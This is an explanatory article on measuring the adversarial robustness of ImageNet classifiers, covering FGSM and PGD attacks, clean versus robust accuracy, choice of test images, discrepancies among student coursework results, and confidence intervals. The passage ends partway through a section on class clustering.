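# Measuring the adversarial robustness of image classifiers on a fixed test set

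## What happens when a classifier is attacked on a fixed set of images?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Its adversarial robustness is its ability to keep returning the right label when someone has deliberately altered the picture to cause a mistake. The alteration can be very slight. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph of a panda that a network called GoogLeNet labelled correctly and shifted its pixel values by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The new picture looked the same to a human, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon with more than 99% confidence.

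Researchers usually measure robustness by taking a fixed set of labelled images, counting how many the model gets right, running an attack program that alters each image within a stated limit, and counting again. The best-known public version is RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field. Students run much smaller versions as coursework. One of these uses 500 photographs and a single off-the-shelf network, which makes it small enough to follow almost image by image.

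### From pixels to a loss

The network in that exercise is ResNet-34, which has 34 layers and was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. It takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so its input is 150,528 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

From these numbers the network computes 1,000 scores, one per class, known as logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then converts the logits z into probabilities p that add up to one:

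pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀))

A classifier labels an image with the class to which it gives the highest probability. *Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2023) lists the five highest probabilities for a few photographs. For a picture of a tench, a freshwater fish, ResNet-34 gave tench 0.9817, barracouta 0.0095 and coho 0.0085. For a picture of a tiger shark, GoogLeNet gave tiger shark only 0.3484 and platypus 0.1978. Both predictions count as correct, because accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability.

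The loss for a single image is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class. It is 0.02 for the tench and 1.05 for the tiger shark, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. During training, software computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker leaves the weights unchanged and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels instead. This gradient is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel value, and each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

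### The rules of the attack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to force a machine learning system into an error. This definition is too loose to test, since an attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of one animal with a photograph of another. An evaluation therefore needs a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes.

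The goal may be any wrong label at all, which makes the attack untargeted, or one particular wrong label, which makes it targeted. As for knowledge, an attacker who has the model's weights and can compute its gradients is running a white-box attack. Most image tests state the permitted changes as an L-infinity limit, a cap on the largest change to any single pixel value:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

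Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered image, and epsilon (ε) is the perturbation budget. With an epsilon of 0.02, a pixel value of 0.500 may become any value from 0.480 to 0.520. The attack may change all 150,528 values at once, and leaving one unchanged does not allow a larger change to the others.

The cap rests on the assumption that so small a change cannot alter what the picture shows, so the original label is still correct. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits of this kind match real threats poorly, but they defend them as well defined and add that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. A model that withstands attacks within the cap may still fail against attacks outside it.

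Goodfellow and colleagues explained why changes of only 0.02 can matter by using a linear model, which multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose each of the 150,528 weights has a size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker who moves every pixel value by 0.02 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by 0.02 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 30. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by less than 0.1. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that they are close enough to linear for the same method to work.

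A robustness test needs an attack because random noise can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues note that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. An attacker who follows the gradient searches for failures directly.

### One step, then many

The simplest such attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

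x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

L is the loss, θ the model's weights, y the true label and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the pixels. The attacker runs the image through the network to get the loss, computes the gradient, keeps only its signs, and moves each pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. If three pixels have values of 0.500, 0.250 and 0.990 and gradients of 0.3, −0.001 and 0.04, a budget of 0.02 changes the values to 0.520, 0.230 and 1.010. The last is above the maximum pixel value, so the attacker clips it to 1.000. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) includes this clipping step in its account of the method. The second pixel moves as far as the first, although its gradient is 300 times smaller, because an L-infinity limit gives the attacker no reason to change any pixel by less than the full budget.

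*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives a targeted version of FGSM alongside the original formula. The attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong label instead of the true one, and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which makes the wrong label more probable.

For a linear classifier that chooses between two classes, FGSM finds the worst image within the budget exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a simple model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate went from 1.6% to 99% with an epsilon of 0.25, a large budget that still left the digits readable. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so a direction that raises the loss at the starting image may lower it a little further on. FGSM computes the gradient only at the starting image, so it can miss the worst image within the budget.

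Projected gradient descent (PGD) does. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard stronger attack. With a step size α smaller than epsilon, it runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
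4. Pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget, and any value below 0 or above 1 back into the legal range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then classify the result.

In symbols, with Π for the pulling back (the "projection" of the name):

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Suppose the budget ε is 0.02 and the step size α is 0.003. A pixel value that starts at 0.500 and keeps moving up reaches 0.518 after six steps. The seventh would take it to 0.521, so the projection returns it to 0.520. If the sign of its gradient then flips, the value moves back down. Twenty steps add up to 0.06, three times the budget, which is enough for a pixel to reach one edge of its allowed range and then cross almost to the other. FGSM is the special case with a single step of size ε from the original image. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*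 (2020) also describes a variant with momentum. The attacker keeps a running total of the gradients so far, each scaled to the same overall size, and steps along the sign of the total, so one erratic gradient has less influence.

### Counting the results

The test is a short loop, and *Tutorial 10*, a teaching notebook from the University of Amsterdam, contains a typical example. The code freezes the network's weights, feeds in the images in batches, compares the network's predictions with the true labels, and divides the number of correct predictions by the number of images. The programmer runs the loop once on the clean images, then again with an attack function that alters each batch before the network classifies it.

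Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that stay correctly classified under attack. The drop is the difference between the two, in percentage points. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct images, rather than of all test images, that the attack turns into errors. If a model gets 80 of 100 images right before an attack and 20 of those 80 afterwards, its clean accuracy is 80%, its robust accuracy is 20%, the drop is 60 points and the attack success rate is 60/80, or 75%. *RobustBlack* (2024) points out that success rate and robust accuracy add up to 100% only for a model that made no mistakes before the attack.

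Each accuracy is reported as both Top-1, the share of images whose true label gets the model's highest score, and Top-5, the share whose true label is among the five highest-scoring classes. *Tutorial 10* explains that Top-5 is included because, with 1,000 classes, a photograph does not always have one clear label. If an attack raises the score for barracouta just above the score for tench in the fish picture, the image counts as wrong for Top-1 accuracy but still correct for Top-5.

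An "adversarial image" may mean any image the attack program produced, or only one that the model misclassifies. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) calls the first kind candidate adversarial images and the second kind misclassified ones. A misclassified image within the budget proves that the attack can succeed on that image, and anyone with the model can run it to confirm the error. When the model still classifies a candidate correctly, this shows only that one search, with one set of settings, failed to find an error.

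Strictly, a model is robust at an image only if it labels every permitted alteration correctly. There are too many alterations to check. If each of an image's 150,528 values may move by up to five levels out of 255 in either direction, each value has eleven possible settings, and the number of permitted images has more than 150,000 digits. Shortcuts are also hard to find, because the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. The accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for those images. Certified methods prove a lower bound, but *RobustBench* (2020) leaves them out of its rankings because they often underestimate robustness by a wide margin.

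Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because claiming it means claiming that no attack works. Mądry and colleagues provided some evidence for such a claim using PGD. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist where their search had not reached.

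### A 500-image exercise

In spring 2025, a deep learning course at New York University set the attack loop as its third project. Several students posted their work on GitHub, including rutujaingole (2025), whose *Jailbreaking Deep Models* names the course. Such assignments are common. In the University of Idaho's *Assignment 1*, students fill in a table of accuracies under FGSM and PGD at three budgets.

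*Adversarial Robustness of ResNet-34 on ImageNet* (2025), a project page from May, gives the fullest account of the New York setup. Its figures for unaltered images match those in *Deep Learning Project* (igopalakrishna, 2025), a repository from the same month that lists the tasks one by one. The model is a standard ResNet-34, trained on ordinary images only. The test subset is 500 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, and epsilon is 0.02. The student first measures a baseline on the unaltered images, then runs FGSM, three kinds of PGD, and an attack that makes much larger changes but only inside one 32-by-32-pixel square. Finally, the student passes the altered images to a second network, DenseNet-121.

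Before any attack, ResNet-34 had a Top-1 accuracy of 70.4% (352 of the 500 images) and a Top-5 accuracy of 87.0%. FGSM reduced Top-1 accuracy to 43.2% (216 images). The strongest PGD variant, a targeted attack of 40 steps, reduced it to 0.6% (three images), which is 69.8 percentage points below the original. If the model had also classified those three images correctly before the attack, the attack success rate was 99.1%.

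The project page gives Top-5 accuracy only for the clean images. Two other write-ups of the exercise give Top-5 accuracy under attack, one by rutujaingole and the other, *Jailbreaking Deep Models*, by a team under the name Nishanth2969. *Tutorial 10* is a useful comparison because it runs FGSM on the same type of network with the same nominal epsilon, on 5,000 images.

| Source | Clean, Top-1 / Top-5 | FGSM, Top-1 / Top-5 | Strongest PGD, Top-1 / Top-5 |
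|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Robustness of ResNet-34 on ImageNet* | 70.4% / 87.0% | 43.2% / – | 0.6% / – |
| Nishanth2969 | 76.0% / 94.2% | 6.0% / 35.4% | 0.0% / 0.8% |
| rutujaingole | 76.0% / 94.2% | 10.4% / 24.6% | 0.0% / 3.4% |
| *Tutorial 10* | 80.9% / 95.7% | 6.4% / 39.5% | – |

These are homework results, and the disagreements between them are a good reason to treat them that way. The clean baselines differ, although a fourth write-up, puneethkotha's *Jailbreaking Deep Models*, also reports 76.0% and 94.2%. The FGSM results differ more. Basic FGSM has no randomness and only one setting, so the same model, images and epsilon should give the same result every time. Yet 216 images survived in one write-up, 52 in another and 30 in a third, so something in the code must differ. One possible cause is the scale on which each student applies the epsilon of 0.02. *Tutorial 10* adds it after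 rescaling the pixel values, where it amounts to about one level in 255. On the plain 0-to-1 scale, it would be about five levels.

Reports don't all define attack success rate the same way. It is usually the share of initially correct images that the attack causes the model to misclassify. Nishanth2969 instead reports the drop in accuracy, which for FGSM is 70.0%, from 76.0% to 6.0%. By the usual definition the rate would be 92.1%, or 350 of 380 images. For PGD the same write-up lists 76.0%, but the usual rate is 100% because the attack left no image correctly classified.

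The students agree only in the last column, which is also the most believable. A faulty attack program will normally find too few errors. It can find too many only if it breaks the rules, for instance by exceeding the budget.

The project page's two other PGD variants illustrate the same point, since they were far less effective than the targeted one at the same stated budget. Untargeted PGD with a random start ran for 20 steps and left 198 images correctly classified. PGD with momentum left 220, four more than plain FGSM, which is strange because it takes 20 steps and FGSM takes one. A student who had stopped at the random-start attack would have reported a robust accuracy of 39.6%. But the targeted attack left only three images correctly classified, so at least 195 of those 198 have an altered version within the budget that the model gets wrong. This assumes that the targeted attack kept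 to its budget of 0.02; the page reports a check of the actual distances only for the FGSM images.

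## Which images belong in the test set, and what should the clean baseline be?

The course gave the New York students their 500 photographs. Most researchers have to choose their own, usually from the ImageNet validation set, which holds 50,000 labelled photographs, 50 for each class. Attacking all of them takes more computing power than most groups have. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues counted the images used in earlier studies and found that most studies had attacked only a subset. The most common subset size was apparently 1,000 images.

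### Random, balanced or filtered

In a random sample, every validation image has the same chance of selection, so accuracy on the sample estimates accuracy on the whole set. But a small random sample covers the classes unevenly, and one of 1,000 images will miss about 360 of the 1,000 classes and include several images from some of the others. A class-balanced sample takes the same number of images from each class. The validation set is also balanced, so both methods estimate the same average, but the estimate from a balanced sample varies less from one sample to the next.

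The average robustness on a subset that covers only some of the classes, like the 100 in the New York exercise, may not represent the full set of classes. Ozbulak and colleagues noticed that many adversarial images end up in a class close in meaning to the right one, such as one brown dog breed in place of another. A classifier would therefore probably be easier to fool on a subset full of dog breeds than on one full of goldfish and school buses.

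The third method is to keep only images that the model already classifies correctly. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework in which people judge altered images, gives the usual reason: an attacker should not get adversarial examples "for free" from images that the model already gets wrong. This filter can be combined with class balancing. The organisers of a 2021 contest, described in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), took 15 images from each of the 1,000 classes and required the target models to classify every one correctly.

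On a filtered set the clean baseline is 100% by construction, and robust accuracy means something else. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, tested two models from near the top of the RobustBench leaderboard on ordinary, unfiltered ImageNet images. One was Swin-L, and the other, listed as Mixing, blends the outputs of more than one classifier. Dividing each model's robust accuracy by its clean accuracy gives the result that a filtered test would have produced:

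| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, all images | Robust accuracy, only images the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 78.18% | 57.26% | 73.2% |
| Mixing | 81.10% | 58.31% | 71.9% |

Filtering adds about 16 percentage points to Swin-L's robust accuracy, although the model, attack and budget are the same. It also increases the drop from clean to robust accuracy from 20.9 to 26.8 points, because the clean baseline rises more than the robust accuracy. The order of the two models reverses too, with Mixing a point ahead on all images but more than a point behind on the images that each model classified correctly before the attack. Both orders are valid, because robust accuracy on all images counts every mistake, including those the model makes without an attack, while the filtered figure counts only the mistakes that the attack caused.

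A reader can convert one figure into the other if the researcher reports how many images the filter removed, since 57.26% is 73.2% of 78.18%. Without that number, the reader can't compare robust accuracy on a filtered set with robust accuracy on a random sample.

Comparing several models makes this harder. If each model is tested only on the images it classifies correctly, the test set differs from model to model. Keeping only the images that every model classifies correctly gives them all the same test set, but the weakest model then strongly affects which images remain. An image that only the oldest network misclassifies is also removed from the newest network's test set. The simple conversion then fails as well, because the remaining images are the easier ones among those each model classifies correctly.

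### Correctly classified images are not equally hard to break

Ozbulak and colleagues built a shared set of this kind with seven networks: AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and two vision transformers, ViT-B and ViT-L. All seven correctly classified 19,025 of the validation images (38%). They call the result a best-case analysis, since the filter removes every image that at least one network misclassified.

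They asked whether the remaining images were interchangeable, as most earlier studies had assumed. They altered each image using the gradients of one of seven networks and checked whether each of the other six misclassified the result, which gives 42 pairings per image. They left out white-box results because white-box attacks succeed trivially against undefended models. The attacks were PGD, momentum PGD, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the size of the change while forcing an error. The L-infinity limit was 38 levels out of 255, or about 0.15, more than seven times the New York budget. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, but any wrong label from the second network counted as a success.

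Then they altered the images without using an attack. They added two kinds of random noise, with several fresh attempts for each image. They also added the same number to every pixel value, trying every shift from −38 to +38. They call this a change in contrast, though most people would call it a change in brightness. These crude changes flipped the predicted label of 9,615 images, about half the set, for at least one of the seven networks.

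That is a surprising number for images that seven networks had all classified correctly, but an image counted as fragile if any one network failed on any one of dozens of altered versions, within a large budget. The result doesn't show that a given network would mislabel half of these photographs after a little noise. The more useful finding is that adversarial images made from the fragile images fooled a second network far more often than those made from the other 9,410, with the same attacks and the same networks. Averaged over the three attacks, 585 images transferred in fewer than 5 of the 42 network pairings, and 1,743 transferred in more than 25.

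Finding fragile images this way takes a huge amount of computation, so Ozbulak and colleagues looked for a way to identify them from the network's output on the clean image. One measure that worked fairly well was Q, the second-highest probability divided by the highest. For the tench in the previous section, which ResNet-34 labelled with near certainty, Q is 0.0095/0.9817, or about 0.01. For the tiger shark that GoogLeNet nearly classified as a platypus, it is 0.1978/0.3484, or about 0.57.

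The softmax formula shows why this should matter. Dividing one probability by another cancels the sum underneath, which leaves

Q = exp(z₂ − z₁)

where z₁ and z₂ are the highest and second-highest logits. The gap between the two logits is therefore 4.6 for the tench and 0.57 for the shark. An attacker has to close that gap, and the shark's is eight times smaller. How far the pixels must move also depends on how steeply the gap shrinks as they change, which Q does not measure. So the link is real but loose. Across the three attacks, the correlation between Q and the number of successful transfers ran from 0.42 to 0.58, and images with a high Q also needed smaller changes.

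Sorting the images by Q and looking at the two ends makes the effect plain. These are the average shares of adversarial images, made on ViT-L, that fooled AlexNet:

| Source images | PGD | Momentum PGD |
|---|---|---|
| All 19,025 | 34.2% | 94.2% |
| Tenth with the lowest Q | 1.7% | 80.6% |
| Tenth with the highest Q | 88.2% | 98.9% |
| All except those two tenths | 31.5% | 94.1% |

Under PGD, attacks would seem to hardly ever transfer if tested on the low-Q images, and to nearly always transfer if tested on the high-Q images. The difference is much smaller under momentum PGD, because that attack succeeds on most images anyway. The choice of images should matter most when an attack succeeds on some and fails on others. It should matter little in a white-box test of a standard model, where the attack succeeds on nearly every image, as the student results near 0% show. It could matter a good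 deal for adversarially trained models, which typically still classify about half their images correctly under attack, but Ozbulak and colleagues left defended models for later work.

They suggest removing images from both ends of the Q scale. This makes repeated random samples agree more closely, but it also shifts the results. In the PGD column, the average transfer rate falls from 34.2% to 31.5%, and the images that do transfer need slightly larger changes, because Q identifies fragile images better than it identifies tough ones. That may be acceptable when comparing two attacks, but it seems a bad idea when measuring robustness, because the fragile images are among the failures the test is meant to find.

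### What the clean baseline checks

Measuring the clean baseline is the easiest way to test the code. The model's publisher normally reports its accuracy on the full validation set, and accuracy on a random or balanced sample should match that figure within sampling error. If it doesn't, something other than the attack is probably wrong.

If clean accuracy is unexpectedly low, the first thing to check is whether the network has its trained weights. With untrained weights, it performs at chance and gets about one image in 1,000 right. The photographs must also be the right size. The tutorial code for SecML's *Evasion Attacks on ImageNet* shrinks each photograph to 256 pixels and then crops the central 224 by 224, which keeps about 77% of the area of a square photograph. Resizing straight to 224 keeps the edges but makes every object an eighth smaller.

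The next step is normalisation, and the constants that Nishanth2969 lists are the usual ones for ImageNet models. For red values, the code subtracts 0.485 and divides by 0.229, which turns the range from 0 to 1 into a range from about −2.1 to 2.2. If the programmer forgets this step, the network receives the numbers it would normally get from a picture whose red values all lie between 0.485 and 0.714, like a badly faded photograph. It may still classify many images correctly, so accuracy falls without collapsing.

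Finally, the code has to translate the labels. In the New York files, each class has a folder named with an identifier from WordNet, a database of English words, while the network outputs a position from 0 to 999. Nishanth2969 used a standard index file to match the two. Numbering the 100 folders from 0 to 99 would make nearly every label wrong, which would be obvious from a baseline near zero, but a mapping that is wrong for only a few classes is much harder to notice.

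This check no longer works if misclassified images are filtered out first. If a bug in the code makes the model misclassify 50 images it would otherwise get right, filtering with the same code removes those images, and the baseline is still 100%. Researchers who want to attack only correctly classified images should therefore measure and report clean accuracy on the whole sample first.

### The missing 28 images

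Among the New York write-ups, *Adversarial Robustness of ResNet-34 on ImageNet* and the repository by igopalakrishna report a clean Top-1 accuracy of 70.4%, while the ones by Nishanth2969, rutujaingole and puneethkotha report 76.0%. The difference of 28 images is too large to dismiss, because a trained classifier in normal use contains no randomness.

The three repositories with the higher figure and igopalakrishna all use files named TestDataSet, so the images were almost certainly the same. The weights were probably the same too, since igopalakrishna loaded the pretrained network from torchvision, a standard software library that the others also list. The three students or teams with the higher figure agree on both Top-1 and Top-5 accuracy to the first decimal place, so 70.4% looks like the mistake.

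That leaves resizing, normalisation and labels. Both groups describe the usual normalisation, and none of the write-ups explains how its author resized the photographs. Top-5 accuracy was 94.2% in the higher group and 87.0% in the lower, a gap of 36 images, which is larger than the Top-1 gap. If the photographs had reached the network slightly too small or badly cropped, Top-5 accuracy should have fallen less than Top-1, because many true labels should have slipped only to second or third place, where they still count for Top-5.

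Wrong labels fit the numbers better. A mislabeled image almost always counts as an error in both Top-1 and Top-5. If n of the 500 labels were wrong, the expected losses would be 0.76n images for Top-1 and 0.942n for Top-5. With n at 37 or 38, the losses would be 28 or 29 images for Top-1 and 35 or 36 for Top-5, almost exactly the two gaps. If the exercise has five images per class, the mapping would be wrong for seven or eight classes. igopalakrishna's folder contains a file called labels_list.json, while Nishanth2969 matched folder names through a different file, so the labels could have differed.

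This is an inference from four percentages, and some unusual preprocessing fault could produce the same pattern. Anyone with the code could settle it by counting correct predictions in each class. A mapping error would leave a few classes with no correct predictions, whereas bad resizing would spread the errors across many classes.

The unidentified error carried through to the later figures. Under the strongest PGD attack, accuracy drops about six points less in the group with the lower clean baseline. This makes its ResNet-34 look more robust, but nearly all of that difference came from the baseline.

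### Wrong labels and the NIPS 2017 images

ImageNet's labels contain mistakes too, and these affect the measurements in the same way. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test images have the wrong label, and a model recognises 80% of the photographs before an attack and 50% afterwards. It can be marked correct only on the other 950, so its measured clean accuracy is 76% and its robust accuracy 47.5%. The drop shrinks from 30 points to 28.5. The attack success rate stays at 37.5%, provided the mislabelled photographs are otherwise typical, because it excludes images marked wrong before the attack.

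This is a decent argument for filtering. A mislabelled image survives the filter only if the model predicts the same wrong label, and all seven of Ozbulak and colleagues' networks would have had to do so. But the filter also removes correctly labelled images that are hard to classify, because it can't distinguish them from mislabelled ones.

Another remedy is to have people check the labels. The organisers of a 2017 contest at NIPS, a large machine learning conference, did this for photographs that had not appeared in any public dataset. They wanted new images so that contestants could not tune their methods to familiar ones. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), they generated the labels with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and checked them by hand. They released 1,000 images for development and kept 5,000 secret for final scoring.

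*SCOOTER* describes the NIPS 2017 data as the ImageNet-like set that adversarial machine learning researchers mainly use. The set is convenient because it is small and fixed, and its labels have been checked. However, a classifier proposed the labels, which probably biased the set towards photographs that are easy for classifiers. A model's clean accuracy may therefore be higher on this set than on the validation set, and so may its robust accuracy.

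*SCOOTER* rejects the set, partly because some victim models still misclassify some of the clean images. It also objects that all the images have the same dimensions and that several have watermarks or look edited. Watermarks and signs of editing are a serious problem for *SCOOTER* because its human judges must decide whether someone has tampered with an image. They matter much less in an L-infinity test, which measures the attacker's changes from the original image, including any watermark.

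### A million photographs from elsewhere

All these subsets represent photographs of things that have an ImageNet class. Xie and colleagues tested outside that population. They started from CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images, and removed placeholders for missing pictures and meaningless images such as icons. They then used an outlier-detection statistic to select the million most typical remaining images, which they named CC1M.

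These images have captions but no ImageNet labels, so ordinary accuracy can't be computed. Xie and colleagues used "relative robustness", which treats the model's prediction on the clean image as the right answer and counts the attack as successful if that prediction changes. This sets the clean baseline to 100%, as filtering does, but keeps every image. If a model misclassifies a wedding cake as a lampshade, it counts as robust on that image as long as it still predicts lampshade after the attack. Relative robustness can never be lower than robust accuracy on the same images under the same attack, because an image that stays correctly classified also keeps its prediction.

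Even by this lenient measure, the top five ImageNet models on RobustBench did poorly on CC1M. Under a 100-step variant of PGD with a budget of 4/255, their relative robustness was above 59% on ImageNet but below 19% on CC1M. Their ranking also differed between the two datasets.

This gap appears to come from the source of the photographs rather than their number, although Xie and colleagues describe it as a gap between small-scale and large-scale evaluation. In their supplementary results, they ran AutoAttack on a random 10,000 of the CC1M images, and the five models scored between 16.3% and 17.6%, about as badly as on the full million. A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but there is no reason for it to make the estimate lower.

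Many web images show things that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, and the model has to pick a label anyway. Its probabilities are then likely to be spread over many labels, with a Q close to 1, so a small perturbation is enough to change the top label. Xie and colleagues did not test this explanation, but comparing Q on the two sets would be an easy way to do so. A label change on such an image is also less serious. If the label for a picture of a birthday party changes from "balloon" to "candle", the model is unstable but has not clearly made an error, since neither label was right to begin with. The fall to below 19% is therefore good evidence that these models' robustness on ImageNet does not carry over to arbitrary web images, but weaker evidence about photographs from new sources that do show an ImageNet object.

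Xie and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between the two collections. To address it, they ran another experiment with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, so that each CC1M image had a right answer. CLIP picked the correct caption from a batch of 32 for 73.74% of the clean images, and a budget of only 1/255 cut that to 21.16%. But the experiment used a different model and task, with no ImageNet result for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the classifiers' drop in accuracy came from pictures without a proper label.

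## How many test images are enough?

Robust accuracy measured on 500 photographs is an estimate of the accuracy under the same attack on a much larger collection. Another 500 photographs from that collection would give a slightly different figure. A researcher can work out the likely size of the difference before running any attack, because each image is either classified correctly or not, and so the likely size depends only on the number of images and the accuracy.

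### The sampling error of an accuracy

Score each test image 1 if the model classifies it correctly and 0 if it doesn't. If the accuracy on the whole collection is p, the average score is also p. The variance of a score is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Squaring changes neither 0 nor 1, so the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging over n independently chosen images divides this by n, and the square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

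SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, because in a reasonably large sample the measured accuracy lies within that distance of the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

| Test images | Margin at 50% accuracy | Margin at 10% or 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±5.9 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 | ±2.6 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±1.9 |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 | ±0.8 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | ±0.6 |
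| 50,000 | ±0.4 | ±0.3 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many images. Adversarially trained models tend to have robust accuracies near 50%, where the margin is widest.

The 50,000 images in the last row are the entire ImageNet validation set, so a researcher who only wants the accuracy on that set has no sampling error after testing all of them. The margin of 0.4 points applies if the set is treated as a sample of all photographs of the same kind. For a random sample of n images from a fixed set of N, the margin for accuracy on that set is multiplied by √(1 − n/N), which makes little difference until the sample is a sizeable part of the set.

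In the formula, n is the number of images in the percentage's denominator. For attack success rate in the New York exercise, n is 352, the number of images the classifier initially got right, so a rate near 50% would have a margin of 5.2 points rather than 4.4.

### Accuracies close to zero

The simple margin is unreliable near 0% and 100%. The strongest attack in the New York exercise left 3 of 500 images correctly classified, or 0.6%. The formula gives a margin of 0.7 points, so the interval would start below zero.

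The fault lies in using the measured accuracy to calculate the standard error, when the true accuracy may be several times larger. The statistician Edwin Wilson proposed a better interval in 1927. It contains every possible true accuracy p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one, with the standard error calculated from that p. Solving for p gives

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

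where p̂ is the measured accuracy and z is 1.96. For the clean baseline of 352 out of 500, p̂ is 0.704 and z²/n is 0.0077. The numerator is 0.7078 ± 0.0402, and dividing by 1.0077 gives an interval from 66.3% to 74.2%. The simple formula gives almost the same answer. For 3 out of 500, the numerator is 0.0098 ± 0.0078, and the interval runs from 0.2% to 1.7%. It is lopsided, as it should be, since the true accuracy has much more room above 0.6% than below it.

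Two of the student write-ups reported that no image survived their strongest attack. Some images in the larger collection might still survive it. If a share p of all images could, the probability of finding none in 500 random draws would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%, so a result of 0 out of 500 rules out a survival rate above about 0.6% with 95% confidence. When no image survives, dividing 3 by the number of images approximates this upper limit.

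### Two models on the same images

All these intervals describe how a result would vary from one set of images to another, so they are unsuitable for comparing two results on the same set. For the New York students' two clean baselines, the interval for 352 correct images overlaps with the one for 380, which runs from 72.1% to 79.5%. That overlap doesn't show that the gap is due to chance, because all the students almost certainly tested the same photographs, and an unusually easy or hard set would have affected both results.

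Two different models tested on the same images also share most of their luck. If the sample happens to contain many easy photographs, both scores rise. The images that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help to decide which model is better, so only the disagreements count. Suppose two models face the same attack on 1,000 images:

| | Model B correct | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A correct** | 480 | 40 |
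| **Model A wrong** | 20 | 460 |

Model A has a robust accuracy of 52% and model B 50%. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate samples gives a difference of 2.0 points with a margin of 4.4, which looks like nothing. McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, uses the 60 disagreements instead. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split of 40 to 20 would be unusual. With b and c for the two kinds of disagreement, the test statistic is

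(b − c)²/(b + c) = (40 − 20)²/60 = 6.7

If the models were equally good, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time and 6.7 about 1% of the time. The difference is therefore fairly convincing, and its paired margin of error is only 1.5 points. If the models had disagreed on 460 images, split 240 to 220, their accuracies would still be 52% and 50%, but the statistic would be 0.9 and the lead could easily be due to chance.

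The number of disagreements can't be worked out from the two accuracies alone, so a researcher has to publish it or, better, the result for every image. Sometimes the totals are still enough to show that a difference could easily be due to chance. In the New York exercise, 216 images survived FGSM and 220 survived PGD with momentum. The most lopsided split that fits these totals is four disagreements, all on images that survived PGD but not FGSM, and four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. So the result is no evidence that FGSM is the stronger attack.

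The drop from clean to attacked accuracy is also a paired difference. If an attack never corrects a mistake, the drop is the share of all images that it changes from correctly to incorrectly classified. On that assumption, FGSM changed 136 of the 500 images, so the drop is 27.2 points with a margin of error of 3.9 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a margin of 5.9 points.

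Pairing can also reduce the number of images a test needs. Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one percentage point between two models whose accuracies are near 50%. This takes about 39,000 images per model if each model is tested on a separate random sample, but about 4,700 images in total if both are tested on the same sample and disagree on 6% of it.

### Five images from each of 100 classes

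The formulas so far assume that the images are independent draws. The New York test subset has 500 photographs but only 100 classes, an average of five per class. A network that is easy to fool on one photograph of a terrier is probably easy to fool on another, so the second photograph adds less information than one from a new class would.

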